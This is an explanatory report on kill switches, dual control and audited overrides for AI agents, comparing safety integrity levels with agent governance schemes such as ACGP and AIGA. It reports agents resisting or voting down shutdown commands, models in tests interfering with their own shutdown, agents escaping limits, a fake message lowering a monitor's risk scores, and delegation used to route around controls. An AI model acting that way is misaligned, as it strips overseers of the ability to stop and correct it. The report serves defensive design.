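# Kill switches, two-person rules and audited emergency overrides: assurance levels for safety-critical AI systems

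## What an assurance level is, and what the three controls are for

An assurance level is a grade, based on the harm a failure could do, that sets how strictly people must control a system and how strong their evidence must be that the controls work. Engineers have graded chemical plants, railway signalling and aircraft software this way for decades. People writing rules for AI agents (AI systems that act through tools, for instance by sending payments, changing records or running code) have begun to borrow the idea. For the riskiest agents, some ask for a kill switch, approval by two people before the most serious actions, and an emergency override that leaves an audit trail, a time-ordered record of who did what and on whose authority. *Core Concepts & Terminology*, part of an alpha draft called the Agentic Cognitive Governance Protocol (ACGP), puts the kill switch and two-person approval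 in its top tier.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers and run a reactor at one of its plants. The agent normally schedules a few hundred transfers a day and adjusts some valves. One night it starts sending large sums to an account nobody recognises, or heating the reactor towards the temperature at which the reaction runs away. Who can stop it, and can they do so without the agent's cooperation? Who should have had to agree before it could send that much money? And if the plant needs to pay for emergency coolant at 3 a.m. but only one of the two approvers is awake, who may override the rules?

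Designers of agent software already treat such actions separately. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for enforcing company policy on agents, lists high-value transactions and the restart of a safety-critical industrial process among the actions that an agent may request but only a person may authorise. If nobody answers in time, the organisation's settings determine whether the request lapses or waits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, records which actions in each product need the user's approval, whether the user can revoke that approval, and what stop controls exist.

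Asking a person to approve every action does not work, however. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) explains that users who see too many prompts start to click "approve" by reflex, while too few prompts let irreversible damage through. It proposes blocking some actions outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person, based on each action's reversibility and impact. An assurance level applies similar reasoning to whole systems, so that a company directs scarce, careful human attention to where a failure would do the most harm.

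### Hazards, safety functions and safe states

Deciding how much control a system needs starts with its hazards. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. In the example, the runaway reactor and the large payment to a stranger are both hazards. They need separate treatment because measures that prevent one do nothing about the other.

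A safety function is what must happen to keep a particular hazard from causing harm. The International Electrotechnical Commission writes the main international standards in this field, and its basic guide to functional safety, IEC (2004), gives the example of a worker who lifts a hinged cover to clean a rotating blade. A hazard analysis might show the need for a safety function that, once the cover has risen by 5 mm, cuts power to the motor and applies a brake to stop the blade within one second. A separate risk assessment then determines how reliably this function must work, based on how severe the injury from a failure could be (a lost hand or a bruise) and how often someone lifts the cover (many times a day or less than once a month).

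To count as a safety function by that standard, "we can switch the agent off" needs a triggering condition, an action and a time limit. For example, when outgoing payments exceed a set sum, the payment service stops accepting the agent's credentials within five seconds. It also needs a complete list of the parts involved. In the blade example, IEC counts the interlock switch, circuit, contactors, motor and brake, as well as any critical action by a human operator. For the paying agent, the list would include the alarm, the person who has to notice it and the bank that has to honour the revocation.

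The safety function exists to reach or maintain a safe state, which IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, defines as the state of the process when safety is achieved (IEC, 2003). Often this means the system is off. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a train that fails and comes to a halt has failed safely. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational health and safety, gives two examples of reaching a safe state: cutting the power to a machine's motor and opening a valve to relieve pressure. Opening a valve is an action that requires working equipment.

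IEC also notes that some processes have a safe state only while someone or something keeps controlling them, and that a plant may have to pass through several intermediate states to reach the final one. If the agent in the example runs the reactor's cooling, killing it with nothing ready to take over removes the control that keeps the reactor safe. Safe states can also be hazardous in combination, as when several units at a plant vent to the same flare at once. Stopping an agent also can't recall a transfer that has already left the bank. Since "off" is only one possible safe state, a company has to work out the safe state for each hazard before it can design a kill switch.

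### What a level grades

An assurance level sets which controls a system must have and how strong the evidence that they work must be. Suppose two companies both fit their agents with a stop button. One has pressed it once, during a sales demonstration, while the other presses it every month with the agent working at full load and pays an outside assessor to check the results. The second company has much better grounds for relying on its button. Bloomfield and Rushby use "assurance" to mean the work of justifying a claim that a system will not do certain harmful things, or will do them only very rarely, so that it is rational to believe the claim.

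IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, turns "very rarely" into numbers. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a safety function that people or machines seldom call on, such as an emergency shutdown, each level corresponds to a band for the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function does not work when something calls on it. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, reproduces the bands:

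| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | fails once in 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | fails once in 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | fails once in 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | fails once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

A SIL 3 shutdown fails to act, on average, in fewer than one of every thousand emergencies. IEC 61511 expresses the same band as a reduction in risk, so the shutdown should make the accident it guards against 1,000 to 10,000 times rarer.

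Engineers find the required level by dividing the rate at which they can tolerate the hazardous event by the rate at which demands arise, as the automation company Omron explains in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* Suppose a company expects its agent to attempt a ruinous payment once every two years and will tolerate one getting through every 4,000 years. The function that blocks such payments may then fail once in 2,000 demands, a probability of 0.0005, which calls for SIL 3. If the agent made the attempt only once in twenty years, the allowed probability would be 0.005 and SIL 2 would be enough. According to IEC's guide, designers can also use the standard for systems that protect against serious economic loss. The demand rate is hard to estimate for a new kind of agent because nobody has twenty years of experience with it.

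Functions that run frequently or continuously have a separate scale, measured in dangerous failures per hour, where SIL 3 means fewer than one in ten million hours. An approval gate that checks several hundred payments a day belongs on this scale. A kill switch, though, may sit idle for years, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until the emergency, and Intertek points out that the interval between tests may matter for such functions.

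To show by testing alone that a kill switch reaches SIL 3, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. That is laborious but possible. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that for trials to be realistic, testers must draw them at random from the conditions of actual use, reproduce those conditions accurately and judge each result correctly. Testing alone is impractical for extremely low failure rates. After a given number of failure-free hours, and with no other information, the odds of getting through the same number again are only about even. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the order of magnitude for catastrophic failures in airliners, testers would need about 115,000 years.

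More basically, the numbers apply only to random hardware failures, as the software company itemis explains, and not to mistakes in specification or code. If a programmer forgot that the agent holds a second set of bank credentials, the kill switch will fail every time the agent uses them, even if it worked thousands of times in other conditions. IEC 61511 states that engineers cannot quantify such systematic failures statistically. IEC 61508 therefore sets requirements for the development process at each level, alongside the failure probability. An agent's kill switch is mostly software, so the process requirements would probably matter most, and a claim of "SIL 3" based only on a count of successful tests would be worth little.

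Civil aviation went further and attached no failure rate to its software levels. DO-178C, the guidance that developers of aircraft software follow, has levels from A to E, set by how bad a failure would be: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor, or without effect on safety. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) lists multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft as possible results of a catastrophic failure. The Australian defence aviation regulator, DASA, bases the level on the worst credible failure. More severe levels require more rigorous development, including more objectives that developers must meet. According to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, a guide from a company that sells testing tools, the levels have no failure rate because the industry has no agreed way to calculate one for design errors. "Level A" therefore describes how carefully people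 built and checked the software, not how likely it is to fail.

AI makes this harder still. Confidence in conventional critical software rests on people understanding in detail how it works, which Bloomfield and Rushby regard as currently infeasible for machine learning. They would instead rely on simpler, better understood components that guard the AI. A kill switch and an approval gate can both serve as guards of this kind. Similarly, under IEC 61511, engineers can claim less than a tenfold reduction in risk from a plant's ordinary control system unless they build it to the safety standard, and separate protection has to supply the rest. By that reasoning, the company could claim only a small reduction in risk from training its agent to refuse suspicious payments.

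The top of the scale is not a sensible target either. IEC 61511 tells designers to avoid SIL 4 functions where they reasonably can, because they are so difficult to achieve and maintain, and to consider changing the process or adding layers of protection. An agent that seems to need a near-perfect kill switch probably has too much authority, and a lower payment limit may cost less than a better switch. Layers can combine: the standard allows a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system together to meet a SIL 3 need. But designers must check that no single fault can defeat both, as a login service failure would if the kill switch and the approval gate both relied on that service.

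### Two meanings of "override"

People use "override" for two acts that have opposite effects on safety. In one, a person overrules the AI, as when a plant operator takes control of a valve from the agent and sets it by hand. In the other, a person bypasses a safeguard, as when the operator disables the high-temperature trip so that a pump can keep running.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems that act in the physical world, uses "override" to mean a person's authority over the machine. Its "Human Override Interface" holds risky requests until a human approves them. In a simulated experiment, the system blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and when the interface was removed, every such request went ahead. The approvals were random signals, so the experiment shows that the interface can block unapproved requests but, as the paper acknowledges,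 offers no evidence on whether real people would approve the right ones.

IEC 61511 uses the other sense, grouping overrides with "inhibits" and "bypasses", and requires designers to specify in advance how each one will be cleared. The concern is that a safety function gives no protection while it is bypassed. If technicians leave a shutdown function bypassed for 1 per cent of the time, between three and four days a year, and emergencies are as likely then as at any other time, the function's probability of failure on demand is at least 0.01. A system rated SIL 3 then provides only SIL 1 protection, even though no component has broken.

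An emergency override can raise or lower protection, and sometimes both happen within a minute. A reviewer who finds only "override used" in a log cannot tell which occurred, so the entry has to name what the person overrode.

### How the three controls interact

The two-person rule, also called dual control, deliberately slows action down to give a second person the chance to notice something wrong. *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards body BIAN, compares it to a vault that opens only when two parties turn two independent keys.

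A kill switch must not have that delay. If stopping the agent took two signatures, the fraudulent transfers would continue while the first person looked for the second. IEC 61511 normally requires a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that works independently of the computer that triggers automatic shutdowns. It also requires the process, once in its safe state, to stay there until someone resets it. Restarting is riskier than stopping, and *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* includes it among the actions held for approval. It is reasonable to let any one authorised person stop the agent but require two to agree to restart it.

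An emergency override is an exception to one of these controls. The manager who pays for coolant on a single signature overrides dual control, and the operator who keeps the reactor's cooling under automatic control when the kill switch would cut it off overrides the stop. Stricter safeguards make such exceptions more necessary. BIAN's protocol is fail-closed, meaning it refuses any action whose authority it cannot verify. That is the right default against fraud, but an outage in the approval system would block everything, including the coolant payment.

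In an override, the company gives up the check beforehand. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* separates controls that gate what may happen from controls that review what did happen. Dual control is a gate, so overriding it leaves only the review, which requires a complete, unaltered record. Bloomfield and Rushby count logging among the auxiliary functions that may themselves be critical. They cite the Horizon accounting system at the British Post Office, whose failures were very difficult to demonstrate conclusively.

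## How AI agent specifications decide which systems need the strictest controls

ACGP starts from the agent, whereas engineers setting a safety integrity level start from a hazard. Under ACGP's *Core Concepts & Terminology* (2026), a company scores each agent on three scales before deployment, and the total determines the agent's governance tier, which is ACGP's version of an assurance level. Other specifications grade agents differently, so an agent may need a kill switch under one specification but not under another.

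### ACGP's scores and tiers

Each scale runs from 0 to 5. Autonomy measures how independently the agent makes decisions, from a fully manual system to one with unrestricted execution. Adaptability measures how far the agent can learn and change its own behaviour, and an agent that modifies itself scores 5. Continuity measures how long it runs: a short-lived agent scores 0 and one that runs indefinitely scores 5. The total, from 0 to 15, maps to six tiers:

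| Total | Tier | Risk label | Required controls | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | GT-0 | Minimal | Basic logging, rate limits | 10 |
| 3–4 | GT-1 | Low | Standard policy rules, human override | 25 |
| 5–7 | GT-2 | Medium | Warnings, spending caps, approval for sensitive areas | 73 |
| 8–10 | GT-3 | High | Approval gates, step-through execution, unalterable log | 73 |
| 11–13 | GT-4 | Very high | Cryptographic signing, isolation, role-based access across agents | 31 |
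| 14–15 | GT-5 | Critical | Dual control, kill switch, pre-commit review | 4 |

The last column shows how many of the 216 possible score combinations (six values on each of three scales) fall in each tier. These counts are arithmetic and not part of ACGP.

The agent that pays suppliers and adjusts valves on a reactor might score 4 for autonomy because it does most things without asking, 1 for adaptability because its model is fixed and it only keeps notes between tasks, and 5 for continuity because it runs all year. The total of 10 puts it in GT-3, which requires approval gates and an unalterable log but not a kill switch or a second approver. If the company moved the agent from the reactor to ordering printer paper, its scores and tier would stay the same, because none of the scales measures how much harm the agent could do.

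An agent reaches GT-5 only if it scores at least 4 on every scale and 5 on two of them. Adaptability is the scale most likely to keep dangerous agents out of GT-5. An agent that scores 0 for adaptability can total at most 10 and cannot rise above GT-3, whatever it controls. An agent that scores 3 can total at most 13, which is still GT-4. In effect, GT-5 is for agents that substantially rewrite themselves. A self-modifying agent that plays a game on an isolated test server all year would qualify with 15 points. An agent with full autonomy but zeros on the other scales, such as one that a treasurer starts once a quarter to move the company's cash between banks, lands in GT-2. The spending caps and approvals at GT-2 might well stop a bad transfer, but GT-2 does not require two people to agree.

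The scoring also gives assessors a lot of discretion. ACGP describes only the two ends of each scale, so one assessor might treat the reactor agent's notes as trivial (1 for adaptability) while another counts them as learning (3). That difference raises the total from 10 to 12 and moves the agent from GT-3 to GT-4.

There is a reasonable case for the three scales, because an agent that changes itself and never stops is harder to test in advance and harder to monitor. Their total therefore probably reflects how likely a fault is and how long it would last. It leaves out severity, which alone sets the level of aircraft software under DO-178C. A company can account for severity manually through its policy settings. For example, the sample configuration in ACGP's *Implementing Conformance* limits a single transaction to 1,000 and a day's total to 5,000. ACGP also allows the "governance steward",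 the software that monitors the agent, to hold it to a stricter tier than its score implies. But the grounds ACGP lists are accumulated interventions and other operational signals, which a dangerous agent that has behaved well so far does not produce.

An agent's misbehaviour can affect its tier, though slowly. Each time the steward intervenes, it adds to a running total called trust debt, and a high enough total triggers a review of the tier. In an example from ACGP's *Conformance* (2026), a halt adds 5 points, the total shrinks by 5 per cent an hour, and the review starts at 10. With those settings, if the steward halted an agent twice, an hour apart, the total would be 9.75, too low to trigger a review. ACGP also requires new scores whenever the agent's capabilities change and recommends them every quarter.

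### The Safety-Critical profile

Separately from the tier, a company chooses a profile, a named set of requirements that a system must meet in full. ACGP offers a Standard profile for most production systems and describes a Safety-Critical profile for high-assurance, regulated and autonomous ones. According to ACGP, Safety-Critical includes everything in Standard and adds:

- a kill switch and, for agents in GT-5, the two-person rule
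- emergency override procedures with an audit trail
- cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which are devices that use a key without revealing it, and certificate pinning, which makes software accept only certificates it already knows
- a tamper-evident log that the company keeps for at least seven years, against 90 days under Standard
- a target of 99.99 per cent uptime, with disaster recovery procedures
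- real-time detection of anomalies
- isolated execution for agents in GT-4 and above, on a network that trusts no connection by default

The override requirement is a single line, with no detail on who may override what.

ACGP's Safety-Critical profile requires at least three stewards to judge a safety-critical action. A decision needs two-thirds of them, but a single vote to halt is enough to stop the agent. The agent also halts if the stewards don't agree in time or if it cannot reach them, and the company may not relax that rule. Because an outage in the monitoring software would therefore stop the agent, the profile sets an uptime target of 99.99 per cent, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year.

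Restarting is much slower. ACGP treats resuming a halted agent in GT-4 or GT-5 as a weakening of policy. Under Safety-Critical, this requires approval from three out of five authorised people, then a wait of at least 24 hours. Under Standard, the requirement is two out of three people and an hour. If the assessor who counts notes as learning had put the reactor agent in GT-4, a network fault at midnight could leave the reactor without the agent until the following night. A company could accept that only if the plant can reach and stay in its safe state without the agent.

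The tiers and the profiles are inconsistent about when an agent needs dual control and a kill switch. *Core Concepts & Terminology* lists both among the required controls for every GT-5 agent, in a section marked as binding. *Conformance* lists them as additions that come only with the Safety-Critical profile, in a section marked as informative. ACGP also sets rules for GT-5 agents under the Standard profile, so a company running such an agent could reasonably conclude either that it needs dual control or that it does not.

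The term "kill switch" has the same problem. For each action an agent proposes, the steward returns one of five decisions: "ok", "nudge", "escalate", "block" or "halt". ACGP describes "halt" as a kill switch and requires every Standard implementation to support all five decisions. One of its test examples halts an agent in GT-3. So every agent appears to have a kill switch, although the tier table mentions one only at GT-5. The table may mean a separate device that works even when the steward fails, which would be sensible to reserve for the top tier, but it doesn't define the term. In active mode, a halt terminates execution, but ACGP runs in passive mode unless a company changes the setting, and in passive mode a halt is only advice.

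The sample code for ACGP's Safety-Critical profile creates a kill switch with dual control turned on. ACGP labels the code as conceptual, and dual control may mean only that two people must approve a restart. If it means that two people must agree before anyone can stop the agent, it brings back the delay that a kill switch is meant to avoid.

Nobody can yet claim to meet ACGP's Safety-Critical profile, because version 1.0.0-alpha.2, dated 12 March 2026, allows companies to claim only the Standard profile. Developers may build the Safety-Critical controls for evaluation and internal testing but may not advertise the result as conformance. ACGP warns that breaking changes may come before a stable version 1.0, which its roadmap listed as in progress for the first quarter of 2026. The drafts still contain errors. One worked example averages five quality scores and gives 0.8825 as the expected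 answer, but the weighted average of the printed numbers is 0.886, a difference 35 times the tolerance that the same document allows.

MeaningStack, the company behind ACGP, calls the protocol an open standard. It sells monitoring for agents and describes its product as built on ACGP. Its software falls some way short of the Safety-Critical list. Version 0.1.4 of its Python package, *ACGP*, sends records of the agent's work to a server in the background, so the agent never waits for a verdict, and by default the package logs its own errors without raising them. A company could use the package to observe an agent, but could not use it in that form to hold a payment until two people approve it.

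There is little evidence that ACGP is widely used. Its community page claims more than 100 production deployments, while *Verification at the decision boundary*, a staging copy of MeaningStack's website, advertises a "first design partner in production". Both claims could be true if other firms use the protocol without buying MeaningStack's product, but both come from its promoters, and neither page names a customer.

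### How other schemes hand out the same controls

Aylward (2026), in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, proposes grading agents from T0 to T4 by their potential for harm, financial impact, data sensitivity, autonomy, capacity for self-modification and the irreversibility of their actions. Chatbots are in T0, trading bots and vehicles in T2, critical infrastructure in T3 and weaponised systems in T4. The reactor agent would probably be in T3, but if it only ordered printer paper, it would probably be in T1 or lower. There is no formula for combining the six factors, so the tier depends on judgement. The operator submits a risk assessment, and a regional authority tests the agent, confirms its tier and issues its certificate.

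Aylward gives every tier a kill switch. It sits in a "kernel", a small trusted component that intercepts the agent's critical operations and that the agent cannot modify. Higher tiers have closer supervision and stricter approval rules. A T0 agent checks in with its authority once a day, a T2 agent every five minutes, and a T3 agent continuously. At T3, the agent must wait for the authority to answer an approval request, which it must do within about 100 milliseconds. People can't respond that fast, so software gives most of these approvals. People are routinely involved only at T4, where a review board must approve changes to an agent if the AI systems that screen those changes find them risky or disagree. Approval might require three of five signatures, for instance.

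That allocation makes sense because careful human attention is harder to supply than a stop button. However, agents in the top tiers, T3 and T4, have the greatest capacity for harm and are also the ones that may refuse an order to stop. When a fleet of them receives a properly signed shutdown command, the agents may vote on whether it looks anomalous. If more than three-quarters reject the command, the fleet ignores it, restricts itself to pre-approved safe operations and alerts the review board. Aylward includes this rule to protect against a hacked or malicious authority, and gives the shutdown of a hospital as an example.

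AIGA has little authority as a standard because it is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most internet standards. Such drafts last six months at most, and this one was due to expire on 30 July 2026. Aylward also describes the tier table as illustrative and open to adjustment.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT), open-source software for controlling what agents do, has three conformance levels, and each higher level gives outsiders stronger proof that the controls ran. According to Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, Baseline covers two specifications, Standard six and Advanced nine. Baseline requires software to intercept every tool call before it runs, refuse the action if the policy check fails, and keep a tamper-evident log. Standard adds cryptographic identities for agents. Advanced adds isolation and signing keys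 sealed in hardware, for cases where a regulator or business partner cannot trust the company running the agent. An agent controlling a reactor and an agent ordering printer paper would therefore need the same level if their auditors asked for the same proof.

None of the 17 requirements across the three levels mentions a kill switch or two-person approval. The closest are a circuit breaker that trips when policy checks run too slowly and two possible decisions, "step up" and "defer", that a company can connect to human approval. Microsoft lists four outside organisations as conformant, two at Standard and two at Baseline, while its own Python version is the only implementation listed at Advanced. Microsoft also reports, based on a self-assessment, that the toolkit meets all 25 requirements of the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework at "Senior" maturity.

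The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has published a profile for AI agents that extends the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. According to Stanford Law School, the profile recommends autonomy levels from L0 to L5, role-based permissions, and giving agents only the privileges a task needs. It also recommends human checkpoints, for example after a set number of calls to outside software or a set time without supervision, and shutdown methods that include an automatic one and a manual last resort.

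Stanford Law School objects that permissions defined in advance do not suit agents that pick tools, request access and delegate work as they go, a tendency the Berkeley profile acknowledges. The objection applies equally to ACGP's score. If the reactor agent obtained access to the plant's safety settings halfway through a task, its autonomy, adaptability and continuity would not change. Since nobody had upgraded the agent either, an assessor might see no reason to score it again, and its tier would not reflect the new access.

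Security engineers have a similar scheme in the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of testable controls arranged in levels and in categories that include human oversight and the security of agents' actions. According to the paper, such standards help engineers see what can go wrong and which controls might be relevant, but do not specify how a running system decides whether to allow, refuse or escalate a particular action.

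### Why a good score should not offset a failure

ACGP's total is compensatory, meaning that a low score on one scale offsets a high score on another. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that this is dangerous for safety conditions, because a system can then make up for breaking one condition by meeting another. A non-compensatory rule treats each mandatory condition as a separate gate and blocks the action if any check fails or never runs.

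One of Zabolotnii's examples, the introductory one in a software vendor's documentation, quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three risk probabilities reaches 0.6, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. If the software estimates an 85 per cent probability that a message is an attempt to obtain credentials, that risk contributes 0.45 × 0.85, or 0.38, and the message goes through without review. Even complete certainty would contribute only 0.45, so with these settings no single risk is enough to quarantine a message.

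Zabolotnii proves when a weighted sum can avoid this. The proof assumes that each risk signal is either on or off, that the gates read the same signals as the sum, and that each signal sometimes fires alone. If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any one signal is enough to reach it, so the sum refuses exactly the cases that the gates refuse. If the threshold is above one of the weights, a case in which only that signal fires passes the sum and fails the gates. In the vendor's example the smallest weight is 0.25, so the two rules agree on every case only if the threshold is 0.25 or lower, and the weights then no longer affect any decision. The proof does not cover signals that take values between on and off.

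Zabolotnii then tested the rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. Half contained a planted violation, such as a hidden password or a path outside the permitted folder, and half were harmless. With the vendor's weights and threshold, the sum let through 56 of the 63 violations that should have been blocked and all 24 that should have gone to human review. The gates let through no violations and refused 2 of the 87 harmless cases. The perfect detection rate overstates how well the gates work, because they missed seven violations in the first run and Zabolotnii then improved the detectors on the same cases.

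A fairer test used 124 cases written by a different company's AI model, which had not seen the gates. The gates let through 35 of 79 violations. Some of the 35 were artefacts of the test or fell outside what the detectors were meant to catch, but Zabolotnii counts 16 of 62 as real misses. A weighted sum tuned in hindsight let through the same 35, and the vendor's version let through 78. The choice of rule therefore matters a great deal when detectors work, but it cannot make up for a missing detector. This is one researcher's study of invented cases in a single field, and outsiders cannot rerun the main test because the gate software is private.

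An agent may also be able to influence its risk scores. Zabolotnii cites a research system that waited for a person's decision before taking any action that an AI monitor rated 3 or more out of 10 for risk. When its developers inserted a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 attempts scored below 3. The same trick would not have worked on a gate that checks for a signed approval in a separate system, because no text in the conversation can produce the signature.

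BIAN's protocol follows the gate approach. A consequential action needs verifiable authority, clearance under policy and a complete chain of evidence, and no instruction can substitute for any of them. Aylward's AIGA is less consistent. Five AI reviewers screen each proposed change to an agent, and a change that three of them rate low-risk is approved automatically. But a change also goes to the human board if any reviewer rates it high-risk, so the two rules conflict when three reviewers rate a change low-risk and two rate it high-risk. For changes to a dangerous agent, the single-warning rule is safer, because the majority rule lets three low-risk ratings override two high-risk ones.

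ACGP uses both kinds of rule. While an agent is running, the steward computes a quality score as a weighted average of five measures. This average can hide a severe failure on one measure. In the worked example with the arithmetic slip, tool safety has a weight of 0.20, so if it fell from 0.92 to zero, the score would drop only from 0.886 to about 0.70. ACGP therefore also has tripwires, fixed conditions that trigger an intervention whatever the score. A low score alone can lead at most to a block, but a tripwire can halt the agent. In the earlier test example, the GT-3 agent halts despite a quality score of 0.95 because it leaked secrets.

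In the tier calculation, no single factor can put an agent in the strictest tier. Adding a fourth scale for harm would not fix this, because the harm score would just be added to the others. Suppose the treasurer's cash-moving agent now runs continuously (5), keeps its full autonomy (5) and its fixed model (0), and gets the maximum 5 for harm. It would total 15 out of 20, equivalent to 11.25 out of 15, which falls in GT-4. The agent would still lack the two-person rule, although a mistake could bankrupt the company. A floor would work better. Any agent that could kill someone or ruin the company would go to GT-5 whatever its total, and every other agent would get the tier for its score. ACGP permits tiers stricter than the score, so a company could already adopt such a floor as its own policy.

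Agents that hand work to other agents need the same treatment. Otherwise, a strictly controlled payment agent could bypass its controls by asking a lightly controlled scheduling agent to make the transfer. Tripathi and colleagues address this by giving the combined run the stricter of the two agents' security profiles, only the tools that both may use, and a narrower budget. Any approval requirement also carries over. In their evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8 per cent of events that broke a policy while completing 86.9 per cent of tasks. It missed about one violation in twenty, which would be too many for a payment agent handling hundreds of transfers a day to rely on this layer alone.

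Strict rules have drawbacks, including for safety. If a 5 on any single scale sent an agent to GT-5, 91 of the 216 combinations would qualify, up from 4, and the extra requests would encourage people to approve them reflexively. Refusals can also cause harm. Zabolotnii gives delayed medical care, denied service and downtime as examples, but did not measure how often real gates would cause them. It is sensible to have few mandatory conditions, tie them to severe harm, and use scores to decide how closely to watch everything else.

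## How a kill switch stops an AI agent, and where it fails

Machine builders have long had rules for emergency stops, and most of these rules carry over to software. ISO 13850 (ISO, 2006), the international standard on emergency stops for machinery, defines the emergency stop function as one that a single human action triggers to prevent or reduce harm to people, the machine or the work in progress. The action can be pressing a button, pulling a rope or stepping on a pedal. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adds that the pedal must not have a cover that blocks the foot.

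The emergency stop function must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a distributor's summary of the 2015 edition. Once someone hits the button, the machine stays stopped until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not restart it. Control Design, a trade magazine, says the operator usually twists or pulls the button to release it, then gives a separate command to start. IDEC, which makes such buttons, quotes a clause requiring the machine's instructions to tell people to look for the reason for the stop before they release the button.

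iTeh Standards' summary of the 2006 edition describes two ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest under control, then cuts it. A heavy roller might need category 1, because it could coast for a minute with the motor off, while the motor can brake it in seconds. A separate standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical side.

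Safety engineers expect only modest reliability from a factory's emergency stop button. Bumpus and O'Donovan, two safety consultants, call it a last line of defence that can't replace guards and interlocks, and give its minimum rating as performance level c, roughly SIL 1. That is enough in a factory because the guards prevent most injuries before anyone reaches for the button. A company that gives an agent wide authority and counts on the kill switch to contain it relies on its switch far more than a factory does.

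An agent also has no single power supply to cut. Commonly, a program on the company's server runs the agent, a model on another firm's computers chooses each action, and outside services such as a bank carry the actions out. The closest equivalent to a category 0 stop is to kill the program, revoke its credentials and cut its connections all at once. The closest equivalent to category 1 is to refuse new work, let the current action finish or undo it, and then cut everything. If the agent is paying a stranger, the company should cut everything at once. If it is halfway through moving customer records between databases, allowing it a few more seconds may leave fewer broken records. A "pause" button that leaves the agent's credentials working matches neither category, because both end with power removed.

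Buyers can't always find out which kind of stop they are getting. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers 30 products, found that some agents that act on their own have no documented way to stop them. It also found that on some business platforms, customers can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. An undocumented control may still exist, but it is of little use to someone who has to look it up while an agent is sending out money.

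### Giving the order

Either a tripwire or a person who notices something wrong must trigger the stop. People hesitate, especially when they aren't sure they have the authority. In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. This can be difficult when the AI comes inside purchased software. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should press the button in that case. Unless the contract answers that, they may have to work it out during the emergency.

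The NCSC issued further advice on 20 August 2026, which it describes as interim. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the advice recommends naming the people responsible for each high-risk agent and monitoring the agent in real time. It also suggests running new agents only in office hours at first, and extending to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Under this advice, the company in the running example would not allow unattended payments at 3 a.m. until it had shown that someone awake could stop them.

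Tripwires act faster than a person, who may hesitate for fear of looking foolish. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, a fault that a simple limit on order volume could have caught. But a tripwire catches only the faults its designers thought of. If they set it too tight, it will stop the agent during an ordinary month-end payment run, and after a few such stops someone will probably loosen it. It makes sense to let tripwires handle large, obvious faults and leave ambiguous ones to a person with a stop button.

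The order then has to reach something that will carry it out whether or not the agent cooperates. Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window doesn't meet that standard, because the model processes the word as more text and may not stop. Turner reports an NCSC warning that, during long tasks, an agent can lose important constraints when the software compresses its earlier conversation to save space. The NCSC therefore advises against relying on prompts alone. In published tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. IT Brew raises the same concern about agents in the field, which have already escaped their limits to finish a task and might also turn off a kill switch.

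The stop command should go to components that the agent can't modify: the server that issues its credentials, the gateway that its traffic passes through, and the system that hosts its program. The people who give the command should log in with accounts that the agent has never had access to. If the agent administers the company's cloud account and the kill switch runs in the same account, the agent can delete the switch, accidentally or deliberately.

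A setting can disable the command path as completely as an attack can. In ACGP, a halt is only advice unless the company has chosen active mode, and an update can change the mode during a session. ACGP requires a record of any change from active to passive, including the reason, which helps investigators afterwards. But if an operator pressed "halt" in an emergency without knowing about the change, the system would log the command and the agent would keep running.

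Even a well-separated path can fail in the emergency it exists for. In April 2010, after explosions on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, the crew activated the emergency disconnect, which should have sealed the well and freed the rig, but the rig stayed attached. BP's internal investigators concluded that the explosions and fire had very likely disabled the system. Similarly, an agent that floods the company's network could delay the message that would stop it.

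Engineers guard against a broken command path by making the system run only while it keeps receiving permission. Time-limited credentials do this for AI agents. A security specialist quoted by IT Brew recommends them so that agents don't run forever. If credentials last five minutes, an agent will stop within five minutes even if the company loses its command path entirely, provided the renewal service detects the problem and stops renewing them. However, an outage in the renewal service also stops every healthy agent.

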